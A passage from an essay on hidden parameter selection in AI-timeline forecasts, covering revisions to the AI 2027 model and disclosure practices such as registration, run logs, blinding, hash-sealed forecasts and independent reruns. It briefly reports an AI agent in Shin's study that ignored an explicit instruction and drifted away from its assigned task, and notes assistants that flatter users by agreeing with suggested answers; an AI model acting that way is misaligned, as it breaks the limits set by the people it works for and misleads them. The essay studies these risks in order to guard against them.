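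Keeping runs by their date should also produce compensating parameters within a single forecast. Among the surviving runs, slow doublings should tend to occur with low required horizons, even though the model draws the two independently. Nobody has published the correlation for these runs, but it is easy to check with the code.

### How the corrections moved the date

Lifland had begun revising the model before titotal's critique appeared, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. His notes from May 2025 give the effect of each change on the median of the time-horizon version:

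| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Allow for research getting harder as easy discoveries run out | 13 months later |
| Make acceleration more likely at longer horizons and less likely at the start | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later |
| Raise software's share of progress from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
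| Update the forecasts for computing power and research staff | No change |
| All of these together | 18 months later |

Fixing the speed-up bug that titotal had exposed added another nine months. In total, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The separate effects don't add up exactly because Lifland estimated each from a limited number of runs.

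The team calls this a substantial change but a normal one in a young field, and stresses that a 30% chance is still a serious possibility. It paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It rejected most of titotal's other criticisms and now thinks it should have given accelerating growth more weight.

The team didn't look for changes that cancelled out, as it might have if it were trying to protect its date. But nearly all the known errors had made the forecast too early. Besides the speed-up bug, Lifland found a mistake that had shortened his estimate of how long AI would take to become fast and cheap enough. The team also withdrew an argument for acceleration after titotal showed that, if anything, it supported the opposite conclusion.

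The reported errors could lean in one direction because the team looked harder for bugs when a date seemed too late. The pattern could also come from titotal's search, since titotal was arguing that the forecast was too aggressive and critics tend to find the errors they are looking for. Nobody seems to have searched the code as thoroughly for mistakes that made the date too late.

The successor model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, partly because it predicts less help from AI before that point. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the team's dates slightly earlier.

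### Where 2027 came from

The team chose the scenario's date before it finished the model. The date matched Kokotajlo's median at the time. He has said that this median rested on general arguments and a crude early version of benchmarks and gaps. Before publication, further modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered rewriting the story but decided that the extra year wasn't worth the work. It noted in a footnote on the website that its medians were somewhat later than the scenario's date.

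The team already had a date to defend when it chose the final parameters, so it had an opportunity for selection on the conclusion. The evidence on whether it did this is mixed. The modelling moved Kokotajlo's view away from that date, and Lifland published an overall median of 2030 although both versions of his model gave earlier dates. But Lifland also wrote that he had probably, to some extent, implicitly adjusted the parameters to suit his existing beliefs, though he had tried not to. He agreed that having so many free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecast.

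That is a candid description of how judgement can drift toward a wanted answer, and most forecasters could probably say the same. It isn't evidence that he ran the model repeatedly and discarded the results he disliked. Without a run log, we can't tell from the code whether he did.

Haste explains much of the rest. Lifland estimates that the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Many people reviewed the scenario, but he thinks almost none of them looked at the timelines write-up.

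titotal's broader complaint was that all the graphs and code made guesswork look like rigorous research. The team answers that nobody can forecast this subject without guesswork, that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and that it never asked people to trust the model completely. In December 2025 it added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Readers would have been better served by that sentence in April.

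The table lists the main findings and the least access needed to find each one. Level 1 is the figure alone, level 2 adds the parameter table, and level 3 adds the code.

| Finding | Access needed | Explanations it allows | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Level 1 and METR's data | Doubts about very short tasks, or dropping points that fitted badly | Selection on fit, though of data and not of runs |
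| Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 | Level 1 and METR's data, or level 2 | Plotting mistake | Poor reporting only |
| Caption said 15%, model used 10% | Level 2, but only the team could explain it | Simplified curve that the team set to reach the scenario's date | Selection on the conclusion, for the illustration only |
| Curve didn't come from the model | Level 3, and Lifland's confirmation | Lack of time, or preference for a neater curve | Mainly poor reporting, possibly selection on fit |
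| No uncertainty in the starting horizon or the 10% | Level 2 | Simplification, or a wish for a narrower range | Selection on the conclusion, but only weakly |
| RE-Bench curve not used in the simulation | Level 2 for the mismatch, level 3 to confirm | Judgement on top of the fit, or ranges that suited a wanted date | Mainly poor reporting, possibly selection on the conclusion |
| Speed-up bug and bad backcast | Level 3 | Coding mistake that nobody tested for | Evidence against selection on fit |
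| Plot of runs that all reach March 2027 | None, because Lifland disclosed the filter; level 2 if he hadn't | Comparison of the website's curve with matching runs | Neither as published; selection on the conclusion if unlabelled |

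## Disclosure that would prevent the problem

With a run log, readers could have checked whether the AI 2027 team tried other parameter settings and dropped them because of their results, which they can't tell from the code. Keeping a log takes little effort if a forecaster starts before her first run, but she can't reconstruct one afterwards. Most other useful disclosures also depend on starting early. Statisticians, economists and investment researchers developed these practices, and nobody seems to have tested how well they work for AI forecasts.

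### Registering a plan

To register a forecast, the forecaster publishes a dated plan before she runs the model. Pawel and colleagues recommend this for simulation studies and suggest archiving the plan on a site that records the date, such as GitHub or Zenodo. For an AI forecast, the plan should contain:

- the model's equations and the event that counts as "arrival"
- the stated distribution of each parameter, and any correlations between parameters
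- the data, with the date on which she downloaded them
- the acceptance rule, which decides which runs she will keep
- the number of runs and the random seed
- the results she will report, such as a median and an 80% interval

The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random draws, so a different seed gives a slightly different result. Pawel and colleagues list choosing a seed for its result as a questionable practice. Suppose a model's true probability of arrival by 2030 is 30%, and the forecaster estimates it from 100 runs. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so if she tries 20 seeds, the highest estimate will be about 39% on average. With 10,000 runs per seed, the highest estimate would average less than 31%, so running the model more times removes most of the problem.

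The acceptance rule has to cover runs that crash or never reach the target. If 300 of 1,000 runs never reach it and the forecaster leaves them out, her median will be roughly the 350th earliest run instead of the 500th.

Registration can expose selection on fit and selection on the conclusion, because readers can compare the published runs with the ones the plan called for. For example, before opening the sealed data for his test of an investment rule, Ryan registered a primary and a secondary version of the rule. The two versions differed on only 13 trading days at the end of the period. The primary version grew by 8.5% a year and beat one of three simple portfolios that used no borrowing, while the secondary version grew by 11.5% and beat all three. His plan had named the primary version as the one that counted, so he reported that the data partly refuted his claim. Without the plan, he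 could have published the secondary version alone and defended it easily.

His plan also said which results would confirm the claim and which would refute it. Ashton wants every AI-assisted causal analysis to begin with a similar statement of which results would disconfirm it. An AI forecaster could write, for example, that she will abandon her claim that growth is accelerating if a constant doubling time fits the next five measurements better.

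The obvious way to cheat is to run the model until the result looks right and then write the plan. Pawel and colleagues concede that registration can't prevent this. The date on a plan shows when the forecaster published it, not when she first ran the model.

Reserving some data for a later test, as Ryan did, limits the benefit of cheating, but AI forecasters have few data points to spare. If a forecaster held back the latest three of 11 evenly spaced measurements, the standard error of her growth rate would rise by about 60%. She would do better to promise to score her forecast on the next five systems that METR measures. Tuning her model to past data wouldn't improve that score, whether or not she disclosed the tuning.

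The main drawback of registration is the time it takes, though much of the plan can be reused in the final write-up. Pawel and colleagues say that registration has reduced questionable practices in other fields, but that nobody knows whether it would do the same for simulation studies.

### Recording every run

A run log should record the time of each run, the versions of the code and data, every parameter value, the seed, the fit to past data, the predicted date, and whether the forecaster kept the run. For a Monte Carlo forecast, the log should also record how many different parameter tables the forecaster tried, because she can select among tables as easily as among single runs. The log needs little storage, since 10,000 runs with 40 numbers each take up about three megabytes.

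A reader with a complete log can see either kind of selection directly. If the forecaster searched for a good fit, the log will contain many attempts before the published one. If she selected on the conclusion, it will contain runs that fitted acceptably but gave unwelcome dates, which she dropped without a good reason.

Logs can easily be incomplete, even when nobody is hiding anything. Ryan discloses that an AI agent scored about 200 configurations of his rule, but the log has only 47 rows. Of these, 33 record decisions to keep or discard an experiment, and the other 14 record final configurations and groups of related tests. The remaining configurations were quick trials inside an experiment and got no rows. If Ryan had reported only the log, readers who counted its rows to correct for the number of trials would have corrected for 47 instead of about 200.

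It is better for the scoring program to write each row of the log before it displays the score. Nobody can then use the program to see a result without leaving a record, and this takes only a few lines of code. The forecaster can still copy the model to another computer and experiment there, which no log can rule out when the data are public. But to hide those experiments she would have to state falsely that her log was complete, instead of just not mentioning them, as she could without a log.

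A forecaster can hide the predicted dates from herself while she chooses her parameters. Particle physicists routinely use this kind of blinded analysis, settling their methods before they see the real result, and Pawel and colleagues suggest it for simulation studies. A forecasting program could add a secret random number of years to every date until the forecaster has fixed her parameters. It would have to draw a new number for each set of parameters, or she could still see which set gave the earliest date.

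Blinding prevents selection on the conclusion but not selection on fit, since the backcast remains visible. The forecaster can also defeat the blinding by working out the date on paper, which is easy when the formula is simple. Blinding makes some bugs harder to find, because an absurd date is often the first sign of one.

### AI agents as searchers and record-keepers

AI assistants make unrecorded searches more common, partly because they are fast. Ashton adds that an assistant doesn't remember earlier sessions, so it won't point out that this is the fortieth version of an analysis. And in a conversation, each new attempt feels like an improvement on the last, when it is really another draw from the range of possible results.

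Asking people to disclose their searches may achieve little. Ashton cites a study of 5.2 million papers by He and Bu, which found that 70% of journals had adopted policies on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1% of the papers published after 2023 disclosed it. Disclosing AI use differs from disclosing a parameter search, but the low rate is a reason to prefer logging searches automatically to relying on people to report them.

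An agent that can run 200 experiments overnight can also record all 200. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, sets out a procedure for this built on four files:

1. The researcher writes an instruction file that states the goal, the rules and the number of experiments allowed.
2. A scoring program fixes the data and the measure of success. The agent may not edit it, and the researcher can detect any change automatically.
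3. A single script contains the method, and this is the only file the agent may change.
4. A log lists every version of the script with its score and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or crashed.

The agent edits the script, scores it, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Shin saved each version of the script so others can recompute the scores. After the search ended, he collected new data and scored the highest-scoring script on them once.

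He tested the procedure by asking the agent to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one that was more accurate than their simple average. He ran three separate searches on data up to 2016 and tested the winners on data from 2017 to 2025. The table gives each winner's typical error as a multiple of the simple average's error, so lower is better.

| Search | Experiments | Error in the search period | Error in the later period |
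|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three winners looked good in the search period, but the third turned out to be worse than the simple average. The searches were about the same size, so a reader who knew only the number of attempts couldn't have predicted which winner would fail. (With only 36 quarters of new data, neither of the two improvements is statistically significant.)

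Shin had asked for a better way to tune one particular method and told the agent, "Do not try to combine with other methods." Elsewhere, his instructions encouraged radical approaches if progress stalled. As gains became harder to find, all three searches drifted toward other methods, and the most successful one largely abandoned the original task. This drift was visible in the log but would not have been visible in the final scores. An agent can reinterpret a sentence more easily than it can get around a locked file, so the most important restrictions should be enforced in code.

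With two changes, Shin's procedure would suit an AI forecaster who wants an agent to improve her backcast. In his version the agent records each result, but it would be safer for the scoring program to do so. The program should also hide the predicted date from the agent, which could otherwise favour settings that give the answer its user seems to want.

Shin cautions that a language model may have read about the later period during its training, so data missing from the agent's files may not be new to the agent. Measurements made after the search avoid this problem.

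### Publishing the runs that lost

When the forecast comes out, its authors should release the code, the log and a table of all the runs, including rejected ones. They should also say how many parameter tables they tried and what headline date each one produced. If they have done a multiverse analysis, they will already have most of this.

Readers need the rejected runs to test whether forecast dates influenced which runs were published. Suppose the authors ran 200 settings, 60 met their stated standard of fit, and they published 20 of those. If the dates didn't influence the choice, the 20 should be scattered among the 60, and the chance that all of them would fall in the earlier half is about one in 140 million. That result would show that the authors chose by date or by something closely related to it, though they might still have had a good reason.

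Authors can cheat by leaving out embarrassing runs, or by adding several hundred implausible ones so that their favourites look moderate. Readers can detect the second trick from the times in the log if most of the rejected runs date from shortly before publication.

Disclosure poses few practical problems. Simulated data raise no privacy concerns, as Pawel and colleagues point out. They posted the results of their own simulations so that others could analyse them without repeating the computation. The more serious risk is to authors' reputations. A critic can quote the strangest rejected run, and an open record of 200 attempts may look worse than a rival paper that discloses none. Journals and funders could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same record from everyone.

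Some forecasters, including Epoch and the AI Futures Project, have put their models online with controls that let visitors change the parameters. Anyone can then see what the model predicts under settings the authors didn't show, without reading code. That makes it much harder to hide how much the result depends on one assumption.

An interactive model, like released code, doesn't show which settings its authors tried. It also hides any choice that has no control, such as the shape of the growth curve or the decision to drop old data. Authors can limit a control's range so that it only gives answers they are comfortable with. The online version may also differ from the published code, as with Epoch's model. Authors could fix much of this by adding a menu that lets visitors load each rejected parameter table and see its date.

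### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster who publishes openly before the outcome proves what she predicted and when, but sometimes she can't do that. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) wanted to forecast when financial bubbles would end, but worried about liability, ethics and speculation if they named the assets. They published a digital fingerprint of each forecast and revealed the text later.

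The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to construct a second file with the same string.

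A forecaster can use it as follows:

1. She writes the forecast in a file, together with the rule for scoring it.
2. She adds a long random number, called a salt.
3. She calculates the hash of the whole file.
4. She posts the hash somewhere that records the date and that she can't alter.
5. On a date she has announced in advance, she publishes the file with its salt. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches.

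The salt prevents readers from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a month between now and 2060, a reader could hash all 400 or so possibilities in less than a second and see which one matched. A salt of 16 random bytes has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to try.

Sornette and colleagues sealed three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and a fourth in December by posting their hashes on a public preprint server, which keeps every version of a document with its date. At first they used MD5, an older hash formula, but within four days they added stronger ones. Researchers could already construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a forecaster could have posted one hash that matched both a "crash" and a "no crash" forecast.

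The team opened all four forecasts in May 2010, revealing its failures as it had promised. Brazil's main share index and the price of gold had changed course within the predicted windows. A European bond index had changed course just before the forecast, and cotton hadn't clearly changed course.

However, the team hadn't sealed a definition of success. In a later round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, sealed a single document covering 27 assets, so they had to reveal all of them or none. The hash proved what they had predicted, but they graded the results with what they called a "somewhat subjective" score, so how well they had done was still open to argument. They gave at least 15 of the 25 predicted end dates full marks, but these successes weren't independent, because at least 21 of the 27 assets had a major correction within three days of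 the last data used.

In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) set the scoring rule in advance. He has sealed six lists of 20 biomedical topics that his software expects to grow. The hashes of these lists carry a date from the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that he can't alter. A topic succeeds if the number of papers on it triples within three years and reaches 100 a year, and it fails if the number drops by 30%. He will compare each list with random draws from the same pool of candidates. He has also written down how he will interpret each possible result. For example, if the lists do no better than chance, he will conclude that his earlier results were an illusion. He will judge the lists in early 2029 and early 2030.

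Gracia keeps the method secret because his company sells lists of this kind. He reports 85 successes out of 120 on past data, compared with about 27 expected by chance. Outsiders can't check how much of this comes from tuning, since he developed the software knowing the outcomes and hasn't published the pool of candidates. He does disclose some of the search, including trials of 262 statistics and 1,320 pairs of them.

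The sealed lists largely avoid this problem, because if a list beats chance in 2029, that result holds however the forecaster produced it. But governments deciding what to do about AI can't always wait that long, and they can't use a forecast while it is sealed. AI forecasters should therefore seal only what they can't publish.

Sealing also doesn't reveal selection that happened earlier. A forecaster can try 200 settings, seal the one with the earliest date and pass every check. She should therefore seal her plan and run log too. Each row of the log can include the hash of the row before it, so that deleting one row breaks the chain. If she posts the latest hash every evening, she can't rebuild the chain later without someone being able to notice. Ryan could have posted a hash of his registration, which would have let anyone check the date of the plan. His files are in a private repository,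 and readers have to ask him for proof that he wrote the plan before he opened the data.

### Counting the seals

A dishonest forecaster can seal many predictions and open only the right one. Suppose she seals 20 files, each predicting the event in a different year from 2027 to 2046. If the event happens in 2031, she opens that file and doesn't mention the other 19. The hash matches and the date is genuine, but this is the same trick as the share-tipping fraud in which an adviser sends out every possible prediction.

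Sornette and colleagues guarded against this by listing every hash in one public document and promising to reveal the forecast behind each one. Readers could count the hashes, but they had to take the team's word that it wasn't running a similar experiment elsewhere.

Gracia's lists are harder to count. He withdrew some early versions because they repeated topics, and he says he declared each withdrawal in a later sealed record, but he shows those records only under agreement. The public proofs are only for records 19, 53 and 54, so an outsider can't tell what the other records contain or how many lists they cover. Nothing suggests that he is hiding any lists, and he named in advance the two lists that test the exact software behind his past results, but his public files aren't enough to rule out hidden lists.

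A public registry could close the loophole if it counted every seal:

1. Each forecaster registers under a verified name and organisation.
2. Each seal states the question, the scoring rule and the opening date in plain text, and hides only the answer.
3. The registry numbers the seals and immediately shows how many each forecaster has made on each question.
4. After the opening date, it lists the unopened seals beside the opened ones, and counts each unopened seal as a miss.

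The forecaster with 20 files would then have one hit and 19 misses on her page. She could avoid showing the misses by sealing files somewhere else, so readers would have to disregard hits sealed outside the registry. She might also ask 19 colleagues to seal one year each, so the registry should group seals by organisation.

Neither Sornette's team nor Gracia used a registry like this. Medicine has a central register for clinical trials, and Pawel and colleagues would like one for simulation studies. Running one for forecasts would cost money, mainly for checking identities, but it would add little work for forecasters.

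### Independent reruns

Someone other than the authors should run the model before anyone relies on it. The simplest check is to run the authors' code on their data and see whether it reproduces the published result. This would have caught the AI 2027 curve that didn't come from the model. The check won't show how many settings the authors tried, and they can make it almost worthless by releasing code that runs only the final one.

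Forecasters need to keep a dated copy of the data as well as the code. When Gracia reran his software on the same files, he got identical output. After he added updates to the database, the software picked the same 20 topics but changed the order of eight of them. METR has revised its time-horizon estimates by much more than that.

Another team can do a more demanding check by writing its own code from the published description. The two teams should compare individual runs as well as headline numbers. Two versions of Gracia's software gave the same totals, but 17 of the successful topics had different names.

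Authors could measure how much their choices influenced a forecast date by giving a second team the equations and data but not the result. That team would choose its own parameter distributions and acceptance rule. If it got 2036 and the authors had published 2029, readers would know that the choice of settings accounted for the seven years. The difference wouldn't prove that the authors had selected 2029, since the teams might sincerely disagree. The test would also work badly if the authors picked friends who shared their views, so at least one member of the second team should expect a different answer.

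Using a second team takes the most resources of these practices. Pawel and colleagues note that some simulations take weeks to run, in which case authors should share intermediate results so that others can check at least part of the work. Time-horizon formulas need almost no computing, so the main requirement is somebody's time. The AI 2027 team paid its critics after publication, but paying them beforehand would have been a better use of the money.

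### What plans and logs miss

Forecasters may not know what their model should look like until they have built it, and Pawel and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee every problem. They recommend running and reporting a small preliminary version, and publishing a dated revision of the plan whenever something changes. Forecasters can still make changes, and readers can see which ones came after the results.

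Unplanned analysis can be the most valuable part of a study. Ryan built ranges meant to contain the actual return 75% of the time. On his sealed data they did so 74.5% of the time, which passed his registered test. He then split the results by year and found that the ranges had contained the return only 59% of the time in 2022 and 84% of the time afterwards. He calls this his most informative observation and labels it as unplanned.

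The first version of an AI forecasting model will probably be mostly exploration, and its authors can simply say so. Registration becomes more useful with the second version. A group that updates its forecast every quarter could state beforehand how it will respond to the next measurements, so readers could check whether it followed its own rule.

Parameter selection is harder to record when a forecaster does it by judgement. She may reject a growth rate without running it because she can tell that it would give a forecast of 2045, which she finds implausible, and no program will log that decision. Lifland thought he had probably done something similar, and even a perfect log of the AI 2027 simulations might not have shown it.

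An analyst can record some of how she chose her parameters by writing down her own expected date before she starts modelling, and a value and reason for every parameter before the first run. Whenever she changes a parameter, she notes the old and new values, her reason, and whether she had already seen the output. She can also ask other people to estimate the parameters without showing them the model. An AI assistant is a poor substitute for them. Ashton warns that if an analyst asks an assistant whether her data meet a method's assumptions, it may confidently agree because the question suggests the answer she wants.

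These notes depend on the forecaster's honesty and self-knowledge, so they are weaker evidence than an automatic log. But they give a reader something specific to question, such as a parameter the forecaster changed three times after seeing the date.

### A disclosure statement

Most of this information fits on one page. The statement here is for an invented forecast by two authors. Its most useful entries are probably the results under the rejected tables and the admission of what is missing from the log.

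| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Question | When will METR first measure an 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours, or one working month? |
| Headline | Median February 2029, 80% interval October 2027 to March 2036 |
| Authors' guesses before modelling | 2028 and 2031 |
| Plan | Public since 2 November 2026, after a preliminary study of six parameter tables |
| Data | METR's estimates for 11 systems, downloaded on 30 October 2026, with a copy in the release |
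| Reserved data | The next five record-setting systems that METR measures |
| Parameter tables tried | Nine, of which six came before the plan and three after it, with 10,000 runs each |
| Acceptance rule | Chi-squared of 19.7 or less on the 11 data points, a limit that a correct model would exceed 5% of the time |
| Runs accepted | 3,120 of the 10,000 from the published table; runs that never arrive count as later than any date |
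| Results without the acceptance rule | Median August 2029 for all 10,000 runs |
| Results under the eight rejected tables | Medians from May 2028 to January 2031 |
| Departures from the plan | The authors widened the range for the doubling time after seeing the first planned result, which moved the median from September 2028 to February 2029 |
| Who had seen the dates | One author chose parameter ranges after seeing predicted dates; the other worked with the dates hidden |
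| Sealed forecasts | None by either author on this question |
| Independent reruns | A paid outsider ran the code and got the same median; nobody has rebuilt the model from its description |
| Missing from the log | About 30 settings that one author tried with an AI assistant in September, and any calculations on paper |
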